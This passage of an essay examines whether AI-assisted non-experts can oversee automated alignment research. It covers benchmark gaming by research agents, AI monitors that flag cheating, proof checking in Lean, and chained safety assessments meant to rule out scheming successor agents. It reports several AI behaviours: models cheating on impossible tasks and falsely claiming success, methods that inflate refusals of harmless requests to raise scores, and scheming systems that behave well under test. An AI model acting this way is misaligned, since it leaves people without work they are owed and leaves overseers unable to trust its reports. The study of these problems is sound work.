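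People also had to anticipate how a method could score well without making a model safer. The simplest way is to make the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long run on a larger model, the researchers rejected any method that increased refusals of harmless requests. The highest-scoring method got 48 points on a combined measure of ten kinds of behaviour but failed this check. The best method that passed every check got 22. Without the check, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful and produced a less useful model.

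Even a good test can mislead someone who doesn't know how it works. All ten winning methods in the main study passed the test of general abilities, but a method failed only if its score dropped by more than chance could explain, which meant at least 11 to 13 points. The models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but all ten together probably aren't. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the test rules out a collapse but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. In the abstract, they say only that the methods preserved general capability.

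The top-ranked method was not always the safest either. In Petri's audits for deception, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The difference between the last two is too small to matter, which suggests that the later benchmark gains did little to make the model more honest in new situations. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures, so they leave the question open.

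The expertise stored in benchmarks also goes out of date. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and agents searching for a higher score optimize against them, just as a model trained to win a judge's approval optimizes against the judge. There may be no benchmark for a new or very rare kind of misbehaviour, which leaves the agents without a score to improve.

### The tasks that agents and monitors took over

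| Task | April | August |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Building or inspecting benchmarks | People | People |
| Writing the rules | People | People |
| Choosing starting directions | People | Agents |
| Inventing and testing methods | Agents | Agents |
| Checking for cheating | People | AI monitors |
| Deciding what the results mean | People | People |

Inventing and testing methods is more a researcher's job than an overseer's. Of the overseer's tasks, agents chose directions within a fixed problem, benchmarks were used to rank results, and by August AI monitors handled routine rule enforcement. This saves experts a great deal of time. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

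People with alignment training did all the remaining work, and neither study tested non-experts, with or without AI assistance. The 28 researchers in the August study competed with the agents to come up with ideas but weren't asked to judge the agents' work, so the study can't show how well they would have judged it, let alone how well a non-expert would have.

A competent programmer with no background in alignment could probably run the August system and see which method won. The important question is whether that person would notice a new kind of cheating or the fall in instruction-following. To test this, researchers could mix the disqualified April entries and the 39 flagged August methods with honest ones, remove the labels, and ask AI-assisted non-experts and trained overseers to identify the cheats. A second test could ask both groups which of several proposed benchmarks actually measure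 deception.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has gone further than alignment research in replacing expert review. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its formal statement, and that nobody has to read it. Few people could read some of the recent proofs, such as Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which consists of 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean.

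A proof checker's kernel is much more reliable than a benchmark. The kernel will reject every invalid proof, however many an agent submits, but an agent that submits a million methods to a benchmark will find some that score well by luck or by a shortcut. Trained reviewers are therefore no longer needed to check proofs line by line.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author says it means. Suppose somebody announces a proof that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but the Lean statement has "odd numbers" where it should have "primes". The kernel will accept the proof, because every such number is the sum of two odd numbers, but the proof won't help establish the claim about primes.

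A milder version of this happened with one of the most important AI proofs of 2026, a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. OpenAI gave the proof to five specialists, led by the physicist David Gross, to examine before its release. In early November, they were checking that its definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the formal version agreed with the ordinary written argument.

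Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported the outcome on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction relied on. A proof checker does not check for either problem.

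Other large proofs need the same division of labour. After the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, reviewers repeated the computer check and separately audited the statement, according to a reference in *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs. Smaller results get less attention. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run further tests on AI-written code before relying on it, and says nobody had yet done so systematically for OpenAI's papers.

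How much expertise the remaining check requires depends on the statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than two. A programmer who knows Lean but could never follow the proof can confirm that the formal statement matches this. With a computer's help, a non-expert can do what once took years of specialist training, which is about as close to full substitution as anyone has come. For the Yang–Mills statement, only people who know the physics can tell whether the formal conditions describe the right theory.

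Claims about alignment are more like the Yang–Mills case. Before anyone can say that a training method makes a model more honest, somebody has to decide what honesty means for a model and which tests would reveal a lack of it. The physicists could make such decisions once and leave the rest to the kernel, but alignment researchers who use a benchmark also have to keep checking how the agents got their scores.

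## Deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy

Deciding whether to release a new model requires someone to judge the combined evidence from benchmark scores, experiments on weaker models, monitoring records and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, and a benchmark can rank a thousand training methods, but neither can settle whether a model should be released. Of all an overseer's decisions, this is the one where a mistake could do the most harm and where a non-expert would have the least to check their judgement against.

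Bowkis and colleagues describe in detail how this decision could go wrong. They use Jan Leike's idea that research tasks lie on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. For tasks at the crisp end, such as proving a theorem or coding an experiment, success is clear and experts reliably agree. Deciding what a research paper implies is closer to the fuzzy end.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether there is one in a photograph. People can also tell good writing from bad fairly reliably, so AI models have learned to write well from human feedback. That success is little evidence that they have good research judgement. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so asking more people doesn't cancel out the errors.

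### A chain of assessments

In the plan they examine, a developer starts with an AI agent that is not scheming. Copies of that agent work with human researchers to align the next, more capable agent. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which gives the probability that the next agent is not scheming. This assessment might be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. At an early stage, a company could even produce it by surveying its research staff. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor.

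A reassuring assessment is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred agents given a 1% risk of scheming are actually scheming. Small risks also add up over a chain of agents. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of approving a scheming agent, the chance of approving at least one over ten generations would be 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%.

The assessors must also estimate whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess its successor. A company that relied on non-experts would therefore have to predict how well they would judge work that no AI system had yet produced.

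Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents deliberately sabotage the research. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, because the developers would then at least know they had failed. They argue that agents with no hidden objective could still help produce an assessment that is convincing and badly wrong.

### Indirect evidence and hidden errors

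Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually measure what they care about. They train a model, test it, change the training and test again. But alignment researchers have only proxies for the property that matters most, and someone has to judge what these show about the real case.

If people often get that judgement wrong, models trained on it will make the same errors, and reviewers will tend to miss these errors because they share them. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI-written research than in human research, partly because training for approval removes the errors that reviewers can see. Agents also make mistakes no person would make. The revealing file name described earlier is a simple example. A subtler one could be wording that looks ordinary to a human reviewer but lets a model recognise a test, since models can sometimes tell who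 wrote a text from faint clues in its style.

The volume of AI research makes this worse, since reviewers under pressure to read quickly will miss more. When agents start to design the measures as well as the methods, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that tries to improve results on that measure.

Models already produce a lot of bad work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%. The developers could count these failures because they knew that no honest solution existed. They have no equivalent way to count how often an agent is wrong when it says that an experiment supports the safety of a new model.

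This last step of the argument is a prediction, because Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate how many errors trained reviewers miss. AI reviewers may catch some of those errors. But the social scientists who checked published papers without AI missed more than three-quarters of the known errors, even though they had the data and code. Safety research is probably not much easier to check.

### Why correction may come too late

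Individual scientists don't have to judge every theory correctly, because later experiments can expose the bad ones. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed, on little evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Experiments are less effective at correcting mistakes in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology.

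If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned system before anybody finds the mistake. Carlsmith contrasts this with research on AI capabilities, where a reviewer's error might waste a training run, but the team can start again. If reviewers wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe, it might do great damage before anybody can correct the mistake, or leave nobody able to try again.

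The argument is weaker for today's models. Developers release them, see what goes wrong and correct it, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Developers therefore still have time to learn from mistakes, including mistakes about who makes a good overseer. A company could let non-experts assess a model that can do little harm and check how well they do. But their record with weak models would be another proxy, and someone would have to judge how well it predicts their performance with stronger ones.

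### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Together they seem to make scheming very unlikely, but the combined evidence is weaker if they all depend on the same unproven idea. The paper gives no figures for this example, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

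Suppose an overseer initially thinks the agent is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper then reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, each one doubles the odds that the agent is not scheming. After ten papers, those odds are 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that it is.

Suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent would get equally good results, so they are no evidence that the agent is honest. Imagine 1,000 scheming agents and 1,000 honest ones, and assume for simplicity that every honest agent gets ten good results. The assumption fails for 100 of the schemers, so they also get ten good results. About one of the other 900 does so by luck. Of the roughly 1,101 agents with a perfect record, 101 are scheming, so the risk is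 about 9%, some ninety times higher than it seemed.

In general, if *n* papers share an assumption that has a probability *f* of being false, the risk is

*r* / (1 + *r*), where *r* = *f* + (1 − *f*) / 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Favourable papers | Risk if independent | Risk if all share one assumption (*f* = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

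The 9% figure assumes the 10% is the overseer's doubt before reading the papers. Ten good results out of ten should then raise that doubt to about 18%, because a test that can't fail always gives good results. If the 10% is the overseer's doubt after reading the papers, the risk is about half that, or 5%. Both 9% and 5% are far above 0.1%.

Increasing the number of papers from ten to twenty barely lowers the risk. Testing the assumption they share helps much more. If further work cut the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk from the original ten papers would fall to about 1.1%. Using papers that rely on different assumptions also helps. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, the risk would be about 1.6%.

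An overseer who knows the field can therefore do far more good by asking what assumptions the papers share than by reading more of them. Non-experts are less able to do this, because the papers may not state a shared assumption, and people may not notice it if everybody in the field takes it for granted. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, a theory that an AI system's behaviour comes from a character it learned from human writing, which training then brought out. Ten papers could test an agent's honesty in ten different settings and all assume that the agent has one stable character.

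A non-expert could ask an AI assistant to list the assumptions the papers share. This would probably work for obvious ones, such as when two papers rely on the same measuring technique. But the assistant may have the same training data and blind spots as the agents that wrote the papers. Human reviewers also share biases with one another, and researchers in the same field share methods and concepts.

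Some dependencies don't show up when a reviewer compares papers two at a time. For example, two coin tosses give three facts: how the first coin landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these facts tells you nothing about either of the others, but knowing any two gives you the third. Groups of papers can be connected in the same way. The connections can also change suddenly. Many alignment papers assume that a model can't deliberately influence its own training. If a new model learned to do so, all of those papers would become unreliable at the same time. A checklist experts wrote for the previous model might not mention the problem.

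### Splitting the decision into parts

If the whole decision is too hard for a non-expert, perhaps an organisation could divide it into smaller questions and combine the answers, as many methods of scalable oversight do.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles. The first is that some of the small questions are still fuzzy, such as how much we can learn from an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model about whether the new agent is scheming. This question is much narrower than whether the agent is safe, but it takes the same kind of judgement, and getting it wrong could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Experts may disagree about the answer, whereas most existing methods assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly.

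Splitting the task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. Some parts will be easy enough for non-experts to judge without training, such as whether a quoted log entry exists or whether two groups of models were the same size. An organisation could sensibly give those parts to non-experts and leave the rest to trained overseers, which would save the overseers' time but not replace them.

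The other obstacle is combining the answers. In a debate about a proof, the conclusion holds if every step holds, but in a safety assessment each answer is a probability. Even if reviewers get every probability right, the overall result depends on how the claims are related. Suppose that an agent is safe only if ten separate claims are all true, and that reviewers correctly give each claim a 95% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. If the claims are always either all true or all false, it is 95%. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 50%.

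Bayesian belief networks, a kind of diagram that engineers use when writing safety cases, might help. They record how each piece of evidence depends on the others, so a computer can do the arithmetic. But somebody has to draw the diagram, and leaving out a connection has the same effect as not knowing about it.

An organisation could also reduce the amount of evidence people have to review. An agent could pick out the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies designed to capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent reads only those studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the new studies are scored on how well it does. People would have much less to read and fewer connections to trace. However, a good score would show only that the new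 studies faithfully represent the old ones, so they could repeat a mistake that ran through the original research.

### When experts are unreliable too

Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic errors in safety assessments whether people or AI agents write them, and they think future solutions may rest on arguments no human can follow. Training overseers may therefore be necessary for this work but not sufficient.

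Successful substitution is harder to define if trained overseers are themselves unreliable. If they were right only slightly more often than chance, non-experts could easily match them, but this would give no reason for confidence. Matching experts matters only on tasks that experts do well. On other tasks, an organisation needs to know how often its overseers are right, whether or not they are experts.

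Skilled forecasters who aren't alignment experts might also be useful where experts are weak. Forecasters have long had to combine overlapping evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues think forecasting techniques may help. Amateurs like Philip Tetlock's superforecasters might be good at turning a set of findings into an estimate of overall risk, if trained overseers told them which findings depended on one another. But Tetlock's forecasters could improve because they regularly found out where they had been wrong, and people estimating the risk of scheming seldom would.

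### Judging the process that produced the work

People without expertise rely on expert work every day. Most patients can't assess a diagnosis, but they can check that their doctor has a licence. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can look at the authors' reputations and how other physicists reviewed it. Carlsmith calls this evaluating the process instead of the output, and thinks it matters more as the output gets harder to judge.

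This may be the most promising route for non-experts. Even if Carlsmith is right that a crowd of untrained workers couldn't evaluate new string theory, they might not need to if they had good reason to trust the system that wrote it. They could get one by studying how AI systems generalise. Suppose people can mark physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not at level three. They can train a model on level one, see whether it does well at level two, and treat the result as evidence about level three. Researchers might also train a model to imitate a trusted scientist closely enough that they can rely on its work where they can't check it, or look inside the model for signs that it is really trying to do the task.

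A model can behave well in everything people test and badly in something new. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the Bowkis paper and formerly chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, gave 80,000 Hours an example in a 2026 interview. Around 2022, he worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which had learned fairly well not to say racist things when it answered factual questions. The team then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions without racism, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. His interviewer objected that more capable models should generalise better. Irving thought that might be true but said people were relying on it too much.

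Even when models generalise well, the training task can differ from the real one in ways that matter. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that shows whether a model is honest, and the training task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly may have learned nothing useful about honesty. To find out, somebody has to judge the agent's experiments directly, which is what people hoped to avoid.

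Judging the process therefore shifts the need for expertise to the people who vet it. A patient can rely on a doctor's licence because other doctors set the exams and investigate complaints. Non-experts could similarly rely on an automated researcher if trained overseers had tested it and worked out where its good record applied. The overseers would also have to rule out scheming, since a scheming system could behave well during the tests to earn trust.

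### Making expert feedback go further

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tried to reduce the expert judgement needed to train a model on fuzzy tasks. One of their two tasks was alignment research. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a research proposal and wrote a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programmes for alignment researchers.

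A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, acted as the expert, scoring each plan and writing a detailed report on it. Ye and Benton first trained Haiku directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 of them. The result was the standard for the other methods. They then tried to reach that standard with a grader, a copy of Haiku that learned to grade from a smaller number of the expert's reports.

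The untrained grader, working from the same instructions as the expert, is the study's closest equivalent to a non-expert overseer. Training Haiku on its scores achieved 39% of the possible improvement. Further training lowered the expert's opinion of the plans, although the grader still approved of them. In the other task, which trained a smaller model to write short stories, the untrained grader achieved only 8%. Both figures overstate what the grader could achieve alone, because Ye and Benton used the expert to decide when to stop training.

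For the research plans, giving the grader a rubric based on the expert's reports did not improve results, but training it on the reports improved them as much as using the expert's own scores, with a tenth of the expert's work. The written explanations were important. In the story task, a grader that learned only from scores soon became easy to exploit, while one that learned only from the written comments did as well as one that also had the scores.

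This is good evidence that an organisation can spread expert judgement over many more outputs, but it doesn't suggest that the organisation could do without experts. A tenth of 100,000 is still about 10,000 reviews. At half an hour each, these would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three experts. Experts would also have to keep reviewing new work as the model changed. Ye and Benton themselves say that training models on fuzzy tasks will require expert human supervision.

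The experiment also can't show that the plans became better research, because it treats Claude Opus 4.5's verdict as correct and nobody carried out the plans. If Opus was wrong about what makes a good alignment experiment, Haiku would have learned the same mistake.

### How much of the work can machines take over?

Researchers who agree that this judgement is hard still disagree about how much it limits automation. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful because he thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science. Some of it is even simpler and consists of improving a numerical score. A lot more involves designing experiments and interpreting results, which scientists in many fields have learned to evaluate well, and only part is conceptual. He would automate the work that experiments can test, then use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Companies also have strong commercial reasons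 to learn to evaluate fuzzy work, though he warns that they may do so too late.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work differently. Empirical research means designing and running experiments once people have decided what they are aiming for. Conceptual research means working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by inspecting its training data or supervising it during training. Cotton-Barratt classes benchmark design as conceptual research, though in practice empirical researchers do it and often find it the hardest part of their job.

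That choice affects whether non-experts can replace trained overseers. By this classification, the agents in Anthropic's benchmark studies automated the empirical research, and people did the conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt expects AI systems to become good at empirical research soon, because it takes nearly the same skills as research on AI capabilities. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no reliable way to tell whether it has made progress. As empirical work becomes easier, good decisions about what to measure become more valuable. An organisation would then need fewer people to run experiments, but it would still need those with the most research judgement.

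Cotton-Barratt also points out that developers might get better at aligning systems than at measuring alignment. Choosing the method that scored best could then give a worse result than following the researchers' best guess about how to train a model. A non-expert would find it very hard to defend following that guess, since it means overruling the scores based on an argument. Even if direct work did produce a safe system, people would find it hard to be confident it was safe without better conceptual research, and they would face the same doubt with every new generation of systems.

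Others doubt that any available overseers are good enough. In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, at a conference on alignment research. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of the debate, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligent AI is probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, replacing trained overseers with non-experts would make little difference, because the trained ones would fail too.

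Irving disagrees despite his own doubts about present methods. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent systems. He expects the evidence from today's models to become less useful once AI passes human ability, because people can still correct most of what today's models do. He also compared a weak supervisor to a weak opponent at Go. A program that trains only to beat one weak player learns bad habits and then loses badly to a strong one.

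However, Irving expects AI systems to get better at fuzzy tasks fairly quickly, perhaps within a few years, as companies collect more data on them. Better assistants would help non-experts, which is probably the best reason to think that past experiments understate what assisted non-experts will be able to do. But an organisation would need to know that the assistants had become good enough. Irving said he wanted a chart of progress on tasks that computers can't mark, but didn't know of one.

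Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving helped to found in 2026, is relying heavily on automated alignment research. In its founding announcement, it describes research judgement as tacit knowledge that people acquire through long experience and close mentoring, and says that AI models do not yet have as much of it as the best human researchers. It warns that some mistakes in work that relies on this judgement will be very hard to catch. It plans to gather experienced researchers and have them direct a great deal of AI labour, checking theories and experiments against each other.

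The organisation does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, and it describes a shortage of experienced researchers as one of the field's bottlenecks. So at least one group that wants to automate as much as possible expects its need for trained people to grow. This is the founders' belief, and they may be wrong. It also doesn't independently support Bowkis and colleagues, because Irving helped write both their paper and the organisation's announcement, which cites it.

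### A direct test

The sandwiching experiments that Bowkis and colleagues propose would come closer to settling the question than exam questions or debates about stories. Non-experts would attempt research tasks with different kinds of AI help, and researchers would use experts' verdicts to measure how much each kind improved the non-experts' judgement. Some tasks should involve pieces of evidence that are connected in complicated ways, to test whether people can combine them correctly.

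In the version that uses recently solved research problems, the researchers would vary how they organised the teams of non-experts and agents and how the teams reviewed their work. In another version, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would use AI to try to find them. This would show which errors each kind of review catches and which it misses.

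To test whether AI-assisted non-experts can replace trained overseers, each of these experiments would also need a group of trained overseers with the same AI help, and a mix of sound and flawed research. The solved problems should therefore include projects that failed.

The proposal relies on tasks that experts can judge, so even good results would leave open how well a method works on the most worrying tasks, which experts can't judge. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly interested in non-experts as stand-ins for experts faced with research that is beyond them. If a method lifts non-experts to the level of experts, it might also help experts judge that research. Such a result would support using non-experts for work that experts can already check, but it would be weaker evidence on whether either group could safely approve a much more capable system.

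Experimenters could test the final decision itself by training small models, giving some of them a hidden objective, and having other researchers study the models without knowing which ones have it. Non-experts and trained overseers would then read the resulting papers and estimate the probability that each model was scheming. The experimenters would know the truth without relying on an expert's opinion. This would be another proxy, since small models with artificial objectives may be easier to catch than a capable model that developed its own. But it would at least test whether people notice when ten papers share a weak assumption.

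Such an experiment could find large differences between the two groups, but it would struggle to confirm that anyone's low risk estimates were right. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of approved models are scheming, the experimenters would need about 300 approvals without a mistake. For a risk of 0.1%, the figure suggested by ten independent papers, they would need about 3,000.
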